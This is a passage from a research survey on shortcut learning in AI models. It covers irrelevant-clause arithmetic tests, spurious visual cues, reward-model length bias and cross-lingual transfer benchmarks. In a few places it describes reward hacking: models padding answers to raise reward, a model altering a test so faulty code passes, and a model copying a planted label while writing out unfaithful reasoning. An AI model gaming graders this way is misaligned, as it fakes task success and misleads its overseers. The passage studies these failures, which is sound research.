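### Altered numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 primary-school arithmetic problems. Models may have seen these problems during training, so a high score could reflect memory. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 of them into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. Harder versions add one or two clauses that change the calculation, while a set called GSM-NoOp adds a clause that should not affect the answer.

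In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both Llama3-8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models and gave each one eight worked examples before each problem. The last two models in the table are early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

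| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The table contains two different kinds of evidence for this, and critics have disputed both.

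New names and numbers lowered accuracy by a few points in most models. But a score on 100 questions is imprecise. For Gemma2 27B, the 95% margin of error is about 5.3 points, larger than its 3.7-point drop. In their significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the score on the original questions as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under a test proposed by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, which allows for chance in both scores. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a commentary on the benchmark, also notes that all but one of the open models were small.

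Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models using a statistical analysis that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight of them. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had stated, and after correcting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Phi-2's deficit disappeared when it could write a short program to do the calculation, so its trouble was probably with arithmetic.

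Długosz and colleagues found a significant drop in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Mathstral 7B, and found no explanation for it other than patterns learned from the training data. The other twelve models may have had small drops that 100 templates were too few to detect. Still, a drop of a few points in small models is weak support for a claim about language models in general.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, too large to be explained by chance. Showing the models eight worked versions of the *same* question, all without the clause, did not restore the lost accuracy. The dispute here is whether the clauses are really irrelevant. In March 2026, the forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant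 clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept 117. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The post concludes that the models had reasonably treated details in the question as relevant. The drop was also this small for GPT-4o, a model from the original study, so the result reflects the test more than progress since 2024.

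However, the filter may also have removed clauses that were not ambiguous. If language models share a tendency to treat every number as relevant, a model used as an auditor will reject the clauses that mislead other models. One rejected clause stated that the goods were on sale for €12 each "last month", which a careful reader would ignore when working out today's price. The two auditing models often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. With 117 questions, a drop of three or four points could also easily go unnoticed.

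Ambiguity probably explains much of the fall on GSM-NoOp, but it doesn't explain some of the original errors. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies and adds that they were 10% cheaper last year. The right total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

### Expected objects in pictures

Multimodal models accept both pictures and text. Many consist of a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that uses them to answer questions. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, developed an automated method to find the surroundings that such a model relies on when it recognises an object:

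1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further prompts filter out parts of the object and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
2. OWLv2, an object detector that can search for anything with a name, scores every picture for each proposed cue.
3. For each cue, the program takes the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
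4. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is in each picture.
5. The program keeps the cue with the largest difference between the two sets.

On pictures that contain the object, the measure is

gap = P("yes" | object and cue) − P("yes" | object without cue)

The same calculation on pictures *without* the object measures how much the cue raises object hallucination, where the model reports an object that isn't there. The table gives averages over many kinds of object for COCO (everyday scenes) and for 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell gives the figure for pictures with the cue, then the figure for pictures without it.

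| Model | Object recognised, COCO | Object recognised, ImageNet | Object hallucinated, COCO | Object hallucinated, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% → 80.1% | 98.4% → 91.7% | 13.5% → 1.8% | 12.1% → 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% → 86.4% | 97.0% → 83.3% | 6.8% → 0.3% | 18.8% → 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% → 80.0% | 90.6% → 72.9% | 18.1% → 3.8% | 9.0% → 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% → 79.6% | 93.0% → 77.3% | 21.8% → 2.7% | 18.4% → 1.0% |
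| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% → 67.6% | 95.7% → 83.8% | 11.2% → 1.4% | 5.2% → 0.2% |

The problem also appears in at least one recent model, Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models.

The paper's main claim is that cues amplify hallucination more than tenfold. The increase was about 10- to 26-fold on the ImageNet classes. On COCO, it was about 5- to 8-fold for four of the models and 23-fold for Qwen3.5. These ratios depend heavily on rates close to zero, so the differences in percentage points are more informative.

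Choosing the largest gap also exaggerates the result. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of pictures, whatever else they show. The difference in its accuracy between two random sets of 50 pictures has a standard deviation of 6 points. If the program tried 20 unrelated cues, the largest gap would average about 11 points by chance. The bias is smaller for objects that a model nearly always recognises, and Hosseini and colleagues report that the gaps are significant compared with a random baseline. The averages in the table are still best read as upper estimates.

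The two sets of pictures may also differ in more than the cue, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller, darker or partly hidden. To test the cue's effect more directly, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the image patches that showed the object, so the vision encoder never processed them. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The missing patches may preserve the object's outline, which could explain why both rates were so high, but it less easily explains why the rate was higher with the cue.

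Prompts did little to help. On HardImageNet, whose pictures were chosen for their strong spurious cues, Qwen2-VL's accuracy gap grew from 6.2 points with the ordinary prompt to 8.1 points when the prompt named the strongest cue. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first cut its hallucinations on pictures with the cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but also lowered its recognition of objects that were present without the cue from 91.9% to 82.3%. The model seems to have become less likely to say yes in general. Telling LLaVA to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds nearly doubled its hallucinations, from 12.5% to 24.6%.

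One reason may be that the bias is already present in the vision encoder's output, which rewording the question doesn't change. Most simple linear classifiers trained on that output still had a substantial gap, averaging about 6 points.

### Length and format as signs of quality

After pretraining, developers commonly train a language model on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

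P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The developers use the scores to train the language model, which becomes more likely to produce answers that score well.

Length can become a cue for quality because more complete answers are often longer. Headings and bullet points can also become cues if careful answers tend to have them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model adds half a point for every 100 words. Padding an answer with 200 words of repetition then raises its score by 1 point, and the formula predicts that annotators would prefer the padded version to the original 73% of the time.

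The correlation between length and quality may be real in the answers that annotators compared. But a language model in training can add words without adding content, and it does so more often if this raises its score. Training on the reward therefore makes length a less reliable sign of quality than it was before. In most of the earlier cases, a shortcut failed because the data came from somewhere else, such as another hospital, but here using the shortcut changes the data.

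*UNMASK* also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for reward models, and found interpretable spurious correlations. It ran only its discovery and statistical steps on these data, so the finding doesn't show that any particular reward model relies on them.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can also teach it to associate an action with an irrelevant cue in the prompt. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code on factual questions and maths problems. Some factual questions contained a meaningless label that looked like a web index. Adding this label to maths problems increased the agent's unnecessary searches by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on GSM8K.

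The reverse experiment mostly failed. When maths problems carried labels that suggested code during training, needless use of Python on factual questions rose by less than 1 point on one set and by at most 3.8 on another. The agent had steadily improved at the factual questions during training, but hardly at the maths. A plausible explanation is that the agent learns to associate a cue with an action only while training is making that action more common, so a cue on problems it isn't learning to solve would have little effect.

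Such a habit forms when training strengthens a response that tended to accompany reward, so the model need not represent how its work is graded. A model that deliberately exploits a grader does use knowledge of the grading to choose its action, for instance when it alters a test so that faulty code passes.

### Does reasoning remove shortcuts or hide them?

There is reasonably strong evidence that scale and reasoning help with cues that people already know about. GPT-4 did far better than BERT on HANS, and o1-preview lost about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed GPT-4's gap between ordinary and negated examples from 31.3 points to 23.0, but lowered its accuracy on the subsequence sentences in HANS by 12 points.

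A written explanation can make a shortcut look like careful reasoning. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the premise is that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and the hypothesis is that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro wrote a four-step analysis, called the two statements "syntactically identical" and wrongly answered "entailment". The models also reported confidence well above their accuracy.

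In this example, a reader can find the error in the explanation. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies a case where that may not be possible. Its models learned to calculate (*a* − *b*) × *c* modulo 38 and to write down *a* − *b* as an intermediate step. If *c* is 0, the answer is always 0, and if *c* is 19, the answer is 0 whenever *a* − *b* is even. (The paper also counts *c* = 2 as a shortcut, although it seldom gives 0.) Throughout training, the models bypassed the intermediate step more when a shortcut was available. A correct-looking step therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it.

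*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) plants similar shortcuts in harder tasks. In one version, the number that labels each maths question is also its answer. A model trained by reinforcement learning can earn its reward by copying the label, regardless of the working it writes out. The paper proposes detecting this by measuring how early the model commits to an answer, since a model that needs the calculation shouldn't be certain before doing it. Early certainty could also mean that the question is easy, so a tester would still want to change the label and check whether the answer changes to match.

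Another option is to require an answer that a shortcut can't produce. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven public reasoning models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters, on whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Because a model can score deceptively well by answering "yes" too often, the test required every "yes" to come with values that satisfy all the conditions. A short program can check those values without relying on the model's explanation.

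## Does zero-shot cross-lingual transfer carry over the task or the shortcut?

A model fine-tuned for NLI only on English examples can often label sentence pairs in German or Hindi too, either because it can recognise entailment in any language it reads or because its shortcut, such as word overlap, also works in those languages. For example, "The dog sleeps on the sofa" entails "The dog sleeps", and the Spanish versions, "El perro duerme en el sofá" and "El perro duerme", overlap in the same way. A high score in Spanish fits both explanations, so researchers need test pairs on which recognising entailment and using the shortcut would give different labels.

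### Multilingual encoders and their benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from multilingual encoders, which turn text in many languages into lists of numbers that a small classifier can use. Google trained mBERT (multilingual BERT) on text in 104 languages, and Facebook trained XLM-R on text in 100. Both models learned to predict hidden words from the rest of the text. Each model uses one network and one vocabulary of word fragments for all its languages, but its training data doesn't mark which sentences are translations of each other. For InfoXLM, Microsoft added pairs of translated sentences to the training data.

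Three benchmarks are common for testing such models:

- *XNLI* uses MultiNLI's English training data. Its test sets contain about 5,000 sentence pairs in each of 15 languages, which people translated from English.
- *PAWS-X* asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same, as in "The nurse thanked the teacher" and "The teacher thanked the nurse". It covers English and six other languages.
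- *XQuAD* contains 1,190 questions about 240 paragraphs from SQuAD, with professional translations into ten languages.

Each test example exists in several languages, so a tester can also combine a premise in one language with a hypothesis in another.

### Sentences in two languages

In *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, Rajaee and Monz (2024) tested what the encoders had learned by using pairs of texts in different languages. "El perro duerme en el sofá" still entails "The dog sleeps", but the two sentences have no words in common. Rajaee and Monz fine-tuned each encoder on English examples, then compared its scores on same-language and mixed-language pairs.

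| Benchmark | mBERT, same → different | XLM-R, same → different | InfoXLM, same → different |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, accuracy | 65.7% → 54.5% | 74.2% → 64.8% | 75.4% → 70.3% |
| PAWS-X, accuracy | 81.4% → 69.2% | 85.7% → 69.2% | 86.2% → 78.0% |
| XQuAD, F1 | 64.4 → 44.2 | 72.0 → 36.8 | 73.8 → 64.5 |

On XNLI, nearly all of mBERT's loss in accuracy came from entailed pairs. The next table gives its accuracy by label. In the "mixed" columns, one of the two sentences is in the language named on the left.

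| Language | Entailment, same | Entailment, mixed | Non-entailment, same | Non-entailment, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.9% | 32.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| German | 61.2% | 28.1% | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| Urdu | 46.3% | 15.2% | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| Thai | 60.1% | 10.3% | 48.5% | 65.7% |
| Swahili | 68.1% | 8.3% | 41.4% | 64.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 61.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 70.5% |

Word-overlap bias predicts this pattern. A model that treats a lack of shared words as a sign of non-entailment should reject most entailed pairs once the shared words are gone, but do no worse on the other pairs. Rajaee and Monz conclude that mBERT carries mainly this kind of bias from English into other languages, especially those with little pretraining text.

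The fall on entailment is much clearer than the rise on non-entailment. The 15 same-language scores for non-entailment average 68.4%, slightly more than the 67.3% in the paper. Without Thai and Swahili, the average falls from 72.0% when the languages match to 71.4% when they differ. The scoring may be one reason, because the figures add up to mBERT's overall accuracy only if a contradiction that it labelled "neutral" counts as an error. mBERT could therefore have rejected entailment for more pairs without scoring higher.

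Thai and Swahili also provide some evidence of the bias when both sentences are in the same language. mBERT was much less accurate overall in Swahili than in German, but it labelled entailed pairs correctly more often and got most of the other pairs wrong. One would expect this pattern from a model that understands little Swahili and relies on shared words instead. Urdu doesn't fit this explanation, since mBERT was also weak in Urdu but did better on non-entailment there.

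### Missing words or mixed languages?

Pairing sentences from two languages removes the shared words but also introduces a mismatch between the languages. Rajaee and Monz acknowledge that this mismatch could be responsible. An encoder may represent an English sentence and an Arabic one as dissimilar regardless of their meaning. A classifier that relies on similar representations would then reject the pair even if it had never learned to use shared words.

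Several of Rajaee and Monz's other results also point to the language mismatch as the cause. On PAWS-X, when the two sentences were in different languages, mBERT's accuracy fell from about 80% to 45.7% on paraphrases but rose from about 83% to 88.3% on non-paraphrases. XNLI showed the same pattern. But the English training pairs in PAWS share most of their words under both labels, so training on them is unlikely to teach a model that overlap indicates a paraphrase. Rajaee and Monz suggest that the bias could come from pretraining, or from shared phrases of two or three words. A general tendency to treat sentences in different languages as dissimilar would explain the results on both benchmarks more simply.

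They also fine-tuned mBERT on mixed pairs, such as an Arabic premise with an English hypothesis. These pairs have almost no words in common, so the model could hardly have learned from them to count shared words. Accuracy on that combination rose from 64.1% to 75.9%, but accuracy with an English premise and an Arabic hypothesis fell from 56.5% to 39.2%. Averaged over all combinations of the 15 languages, accuracy was 54.9%, versus 55.3% after ordinary English training. If a bias learned from English pairs were the main obstacle, training without shared words as a cue should have helped more widely.

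In another exception, mBERT and XLM-R answered English questions about as well as questions in the paragraph's own language, even when that language had little pretraining text. English questions share few words with an Arabic or Hindi paragraph, so the models could find answers without much literal overlap. Overlap still seems to matter within a language. In the fifth of questions that were hardest for mBERT, the words shared with the paragraph were on average about twice as far from the answer as in the easiest fifth. This is only a correlation, and such questions may be harder for people too.

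InfoXLM lost 5.1 points on XNLI when the languages differed, compared with 11.2 for mBERT and 9.4 for XLM-R, although all three learned NLI from the same English examples. InfoXLM's training on translations evidently reduces the mismatch between languages, but it does not necessarily remove the shortcut. If an encoder gives "dog" and "perro" nearly the same representation, a classifier can count them as a shared word, and word-overlap bias then works across languages too.

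Mixing languages also leaves cues inside the hypothesis intact. After English training, mBERT scored 71.3% with a German premise and an English hypothesis but 64.1% with the languages reversed. For Arabic and English, the scores were 64.1% and 56.5%. mBERT may have done better with English hypotheses because it used the giveaway words that Gururangan and colleagues found in them, or because understanding the hypothesis matters more than understanding the premise. Its average score of 54.5% on mixed pairs is close to the 54 to 55% that hypothesis-only classifiers reached on MultiNLI. But hypothesis cues alone would not explain why mBERT rejected so many entailed pairs in particular.

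The mixed-language test is good evidence that the encoders match meanings between languages less reliably than ordinary benchmark scores suggest, but weaker evidence that they had learned to count shared words.

### Training on shuffled words

In a second experiment, Rajaee and Monz shuffled the words of the English training examples before fine-tuning mBERT. For XNLI and PAWS-X, they shuffled each sentence separately. For question answering, they shuffled the question but left the paragraph in order. They then tested the model on unshuffled text.

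| Benchmark | Same language, normal → shuffled training | Different languages, normal → shuffled training |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, accuracy | 65.7% → 63.8% | 54.5% → 52.4% |
| XQuAD, F1 | 64.4 → 62.8 | 44.2 → 40.6 |
| PAWS-X, accuracy | 81.4% → 55.4% | 69.2% → 56.1% |

Rajaee and Monz call the shuffled data meaningless and conclude that the models depend more on surface patterns than on understanding, but the shuffled training examples still contained a good deal of information about the task, along with shortcuts such as shared words and negation. Shuffling removes only word order. Someone who reads "stage guitar a on playing is man a" and "music a making man is" can still guess that the first entails the second, because "guitar" and "music" keep their meanings. A question about which division of ABC handles television distribution is also recognisable in any order.

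The encoder had also learned word order during pretraining, and fine-tuning on shuffled text may not have erased it. The test sentences were in normal order. The experiment shows that a model can reach most of the usual XNLI score without word order in its fine-tuning examples. Testing whether the trained model uses word order would require changing the order in the test sentences, as in HANS, the English challenge set for word-overlap bias.

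This is still a serious problem for XNLI as a test of transfer. Training on sentences with shuffled words lowers scores by only two points, so the benchmark can't be used to distinguish a model that transfers knowledge of grammar from one that transfers associations between words.

PAWS-X can partly distinguish the task from the shortcut. "The nurse thanked the teacher" and "The teacher thanked the nurse" cannot be told apart once shuffled, because they contain the same words. The model trained on shuffled pairs did little better than guessing. The normally trained model, which had seen labelled examples only in English, scored 84.6% in German and 72.8% in Korean. It must therefore have carried over something that depends on word order, not just a count of shared words, though this could still be a narrower rule than the intended one.

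### A challenge set in Chinese

*Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tests directly whether word-overlap bias carries over to Chinese, using a Chinese challenge set modelled on HANS. The set has 1,941 sentence pairs generated from 40 templates. In one lexical-overlap pair, the premise means "We left the bank clerk in the cinema" and the hypothesis means "The bank clerk left us in the cinema". In one subsequence pair, the premise means "Who told you that all lawyers wear suits" and the hypothesis means "All lawyers wear suits". On a sample of the pairs, the majority answer of five Chinese speakers was right 98% of the time.

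The researchers fine-tuned the large version of XLM-R on English data only, on Chinese data only, or on both. The Chinese data came from OCNLI, a set of 50,000 examples that annotators wrote in Chinese. For comparison, they fine-tuned a RoBERTa model pretrained only on Chinese.

| Model and NLI training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Entailment correct | Non-entailment correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
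| XLM-R, MultiNLI (English) | 73.1% | 49.0% | 100% | 53.9% |
| XLM-R, four English datasets | 77.6% | 47.1% | 100% | 57.8% |
| XLM-R, OCNLI (Chinese) | 65.8% | 50.7% | 99.9% | 47.1% |
| Chinese RoBERTa, OCNLI | 75.4% | 61.5% | 99.7% | 60.9% |
| XLM-R, four English datasets and OCNLI | 81.6% | 71.2% | 100% | 70.6% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise how well transfer worked. On lexical overlap, XLM-R trained on English did about as well as the best model trained only on Chinese. On subsequences it scored at most about 49%, compared with 61.5%, and they suggest that a monolingual model may be preferable in such cases. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference between the two pretrained models rather than from the training language, because XLM-R scored only 50.7% when trained on the same Chinese examples as RoBERTa.

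The last two columns are more informative about the shortcut. XLM-R trained on English, with no labelled Chinese examples, recognised every entailed pair but wrongly accepted more than 40% of the others. Every hypothesis in this set consists of words from the premise, so a model with word-overlap bias would make these one-sided errors. Both sentences are in the same language, unlike in the mixed-language test, so a language mismatch can't be responsible. Unfamiliar sentence patterns may have added to the errors but, as with the English HANS, don't explain why they were so one-sided. This is the best evidence here that a shortcut learned in English can carry over to another language, though pretraining may have contributed to it.

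XLM-R transferred more than the shortcut. Hu and colleagues also tested Chinese four-character idioms, including one that literally describes hitting the grass and startling a snake but means carelessly alerting an enemy. In these examples, the figurative reading was entailed and the literal one was not. A model that relied on word-for-word similarity to the premise would tend to label the literal reading as entailed. XLM-R trained only on English scored 74.3%, compared with 68.0% for the best Chinese RoBERTa.

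The researchers also tested the effect of negation by adding irrelevant statements to the hypothesis, some with a negation and some without. XLM-R trained on the four English datasets was 54.7% accurate without negation and 53.6% accurate with it. The small difference suggests that the shortcut learned from English, treating negation as a sign of contradiction, had little effect in Chinese. However, the average could hide some of the effect, because gains on contradictions can partly offset losses on other labels.

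### Would training in more languages help?

Training on English and Chinese together (last row of the table) improved accuracy on non-entailment from 57.8% to 70.6%. The Chinese data can't have helped by being free of the bias, because 79.5% of the OCNLI examples with the relevant kinds of overlap were entailed. The improvement also doesn't show that learning from two languages is better in itself, since only the combined model of the two had seen labelled examples in the test language.

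*Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2025) shows how much a difference in training set size can matter. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "date" in "went for a date" and "marked this date on my calendar". A model trained on all the available languages often did better than models trained on one, but it had 122,400 training examples, while the English model had 15,100. When each training set was cut to 8,750 examples, XLM-R trained on all the languages lost five points on two of the test sets, while XLM-R trained on English lost less than one.

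The multilingual model also had an advantage because its training data included most of the test languages. When the researchers excluded the test language from training, English-only training did at least as well in every comparison. It scored 79.9% in Hindi, compared with 76.6% for multilingual training, but only 78.4% against 78.3% on one Chinese test set. Results for three other models were broadly similar, except that German was the best single language to train them on. The study concerns word meanings and doesn't measure reliance on any particular shortcut. Claims about how multilingual training affects such reliance would also need equal amounts of training data and a test language that none of the models has trained on.

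Words shared between languages can also act as a shortcut. A model trained to find names in French text can label "Tour Eiffel" as a place in a Breton sentence without understanding the sentence, because the name is the same in both languages. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) replaced such shared names with names found only in the second language, such as the Breton name for the Arc de Triomphe. Across 13 language pairs, they found that transfer in mBERT and XLM-R depended largely on how many names the two languages had in common.

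### Facts that large language models cannot recall in another language

Recent research on large language models has concentrated on a different kind of failure, in which a model may answer a factual question correctly in German but not in Hindi. This resembles shortcut learning because a good score in one language does not carry over to another. But a model that cannot retrieve a fact is not necessarily using a wrong rule. A shared shortcut would cause the same kind of mistake in both languages whenever the cue was misleading.

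*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) measured this failure with questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. One question might ask who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known in Germany but probably rare in text in other languages. The benchmark contains 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. Its transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in another language.

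The best models of early 2025 had transfer scores of about 65%. Goldman and colleagues then gave one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, increasing amounts of help:

| Information given with the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| Name of the source language | 70.0% |
| Title of the article in the source language | 75.8% |
| The relevant article text in the source language | 96.0% |

Gemini could nearly always answer a question in one language when given the relevant passage in another. mBERT and XLM-R did badly at a similar task in Rajaee and Monz's experiments. Since Gemini could understand the questions and connect the two languages, its low score without the passage must come mainly from failing to recall the fact.

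Part of the difficulty comes from the writing system. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and a second set of local-knowledge questions. They adjusted for each model's general ability, its reading comprehension in the language of the question, and the difficulty of the questions from each source language. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question and the original knowledge shared a script. Sharing a language family made no significant difference.

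Names are one likely reason accuracy is lower when a question is in a different script. "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German and Indonesian, but a Hindi question spells it in another script, so the model has to work out which name is meant. To test this, the researchers inserted the name in its original spelling at the start of the model's reasoning. For the largest Qwen3 model they tested, this raised accuracy from 26.1% to 28.6% on questions in a different script and left it at 32.7% on questions in the same script. The gap narrowed from 6.6 points to 4.1, so difficulty recognising the name explains some of it, but not most. The translated questions may also have been more ambiguous when a rare name had no standard spelling in the new script.

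### Knowledge or a plausible guess?

A model can answer a question correctly in another language by guessing, even if the fact hasn't transferred. Someone who has never heard of a Persian poet might still guess that he was born in Iran. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, designed an experiment to separate such guesses from knowledge. They continued pretraining a small English language model on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts, so that the model could know these facts only from English.

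For each fact, the model had to choose among five answers. In an easy version, the four wrong answers were picked at random from other facts of the same type. In a hard version, they resembled the right one, so a question about an Iranian figure's birthplace, for example, offered other large Iranian cities. The table gives the share of facts answered correctly in Persian among those the model got right in English.

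| Facts | Persian training, easy → hard | No Persian training, easy → hard |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.9% → 39.9% | 33.7% → 27.5% |
| Of general interest | 48.7% → 41.5% | 31.8% → 27.4% |
| Related to Persian culture | 55.2% → 25.0% | 44.2% → 29.2% |

In the easy version, facts about Persian culture seemed to transfer best. In the hard version, the trained model did worse on these facts than a model without any Persian training. That comparison rests on very few facts, because the trained model had answered only about 24 of them correctly in English, so its score of 25.0% represents six facts. The overall drop of ten points is more reliable, and suggests that plausible associations can make transfer look considerably better than it is.

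Some knowledge did transfer. In the hard version, the model trained on Persian was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. Without Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. Deleting a similar amount of Persian text at random left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the amount of text removed doesn't explain why transfer was so limited.

The experiment doesn't show that the *guessing rule* came from English. The deleted sentences mentioned particular people, but the model was still trained on text about many others with Persian names, and could have learned from that text that such people tend to come from Iranian cities. The study tested one pair of languages on a model with 572 million parameters, and the size of the effect may be different in much larger models.

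### Is transfer improving?

Accuracy in other languages has risen as models have improved, but a model that gets better at English maths will usually also get better at Swahili maths. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tried to measure transfer separately from general ability. They asked each question ten times in the source language and ten times in each of the others. If *s* is the share of correct answers to a question in the source language and *t* is the average share in the other languages, they fit the line

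*t* = *m* × *s*

to all the questions. The slope *m* is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. A model that answers a question correctly eight times out of ten in English and six times out of ten elsewhere has a ratio of 0.75 on that question. With perfect transfer, *m* would be 1.

The smaller version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, scored 18.0% on translated ECLeKTic questions and the larger version scored 25.4%, but *m* was about 0.82 for both. The larger model had learned more facts and transferred about the same proportion of them. Among 20 models from 2024 to 2026, the newer ones scored higher on two reasoning benchmarks. The median rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on a corrected set of translated GSM8K problems, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has multiple-choice questions in 29 languages. The newer models showed no clear improvement on ECLeKTic, the only one of the three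 benchmarks where a different script reduced transfer.

A high HAT score does not rule out a shared shortcut. Suppose the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually right and stays the longest in translation. A model that always chose it would give the same answers in every language and have a HAT score of exactly 1. Bajpai and colleagues note that contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, could also raise the score. The steady progress on reasoning benchmarks therefore shows that models have become more consistent across languages, whatever rule they use to answer.

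In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) adapted the 100 templates of GSM-Symbolic to 15 languages and generated 20 new versions of each, which reduced the role of memorised answers. Larger models and models with reasoning switched on did better. Accuracy was lower in languages with less text on the web and in those whose grammar differs more from English. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

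Some of that difference comes from answer formatting rather than arithmetic. Models gave answers in the requested format 94.5% of the time in German but 77.1% in Marathi, and the researchers counted answers that their program couldn't read as wrong. Models also made more mistakes in low-resource languages at every stage of a solution, from picking out the numbers to giving the final result.

Comparing the original problems with the new versions gives more direct evidence about shortcuts. Accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the new versions on average. The drop was smallest in English, at 1.7 points, and largest in Russian, at 5.5, though the English figure is uncertain enough that there may have been no drop. The size of the drop was unrelated to how much text is available in a language or how distant the language is from English, though both predicted overall accuracy.

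If models had memorised the original English problems and could use that memory only in English, the drop should have been largest in English. A model might instead recognise a familiar problem in Russian and reproduce a solution it had learned in English, which would be a shortcut that crosses languages. But the new versions may just be harder, because Długosz and colleagues found larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, and templates derived from it could have carried those numbers into all 15 languages. Comparing the originals only with new versions whose numbers are no larger would help separate these explanations.

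## How does translation change the cues in multilingual benchmarks?

Translating a test set can weaken a cue that a model learned in English, introduce a new one, or change the right answer. This affects much of the evidence on multilingual models, because most of their test sets were first written in English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 recent benchmarks in 219 languages, counted each dataset once for every language it covers and found that 56% of these versions were translations.

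Developers translate benchmarks partly to save money, since hiring a translation service is easier than finding annotators and experts for every language. Translation also gives every language the same questions, so comparing scores across languages seems fair. XNLI set the pattern, and benchmarks for question answering, common sense and arithmetic followed it, according to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026). The same paper notes that the communities that most need benchmarks in their own languages are the least likely to have the money to build them.

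Training data for most tasks exist mainly in English, and there are three common ways to use them for a test in another language.

| Set-up | Training text | Test text |
|---|---|---|
| Translate-test: translate the test set into English by machine | Original English | Machine translation |
| Translate-train: translate the training set into the test language by machine | Machine translation | Human translation |
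| Zero-shot: train a multilingual model in English and test it directly | Original English | Human translation |

In all three set-ups, the model trains on one kind of text and is tested on another. Under translate-test, XNLI's sentences have been translated twice, first from English by people and then back into English by machine.

### Lost word overlap in XNLI

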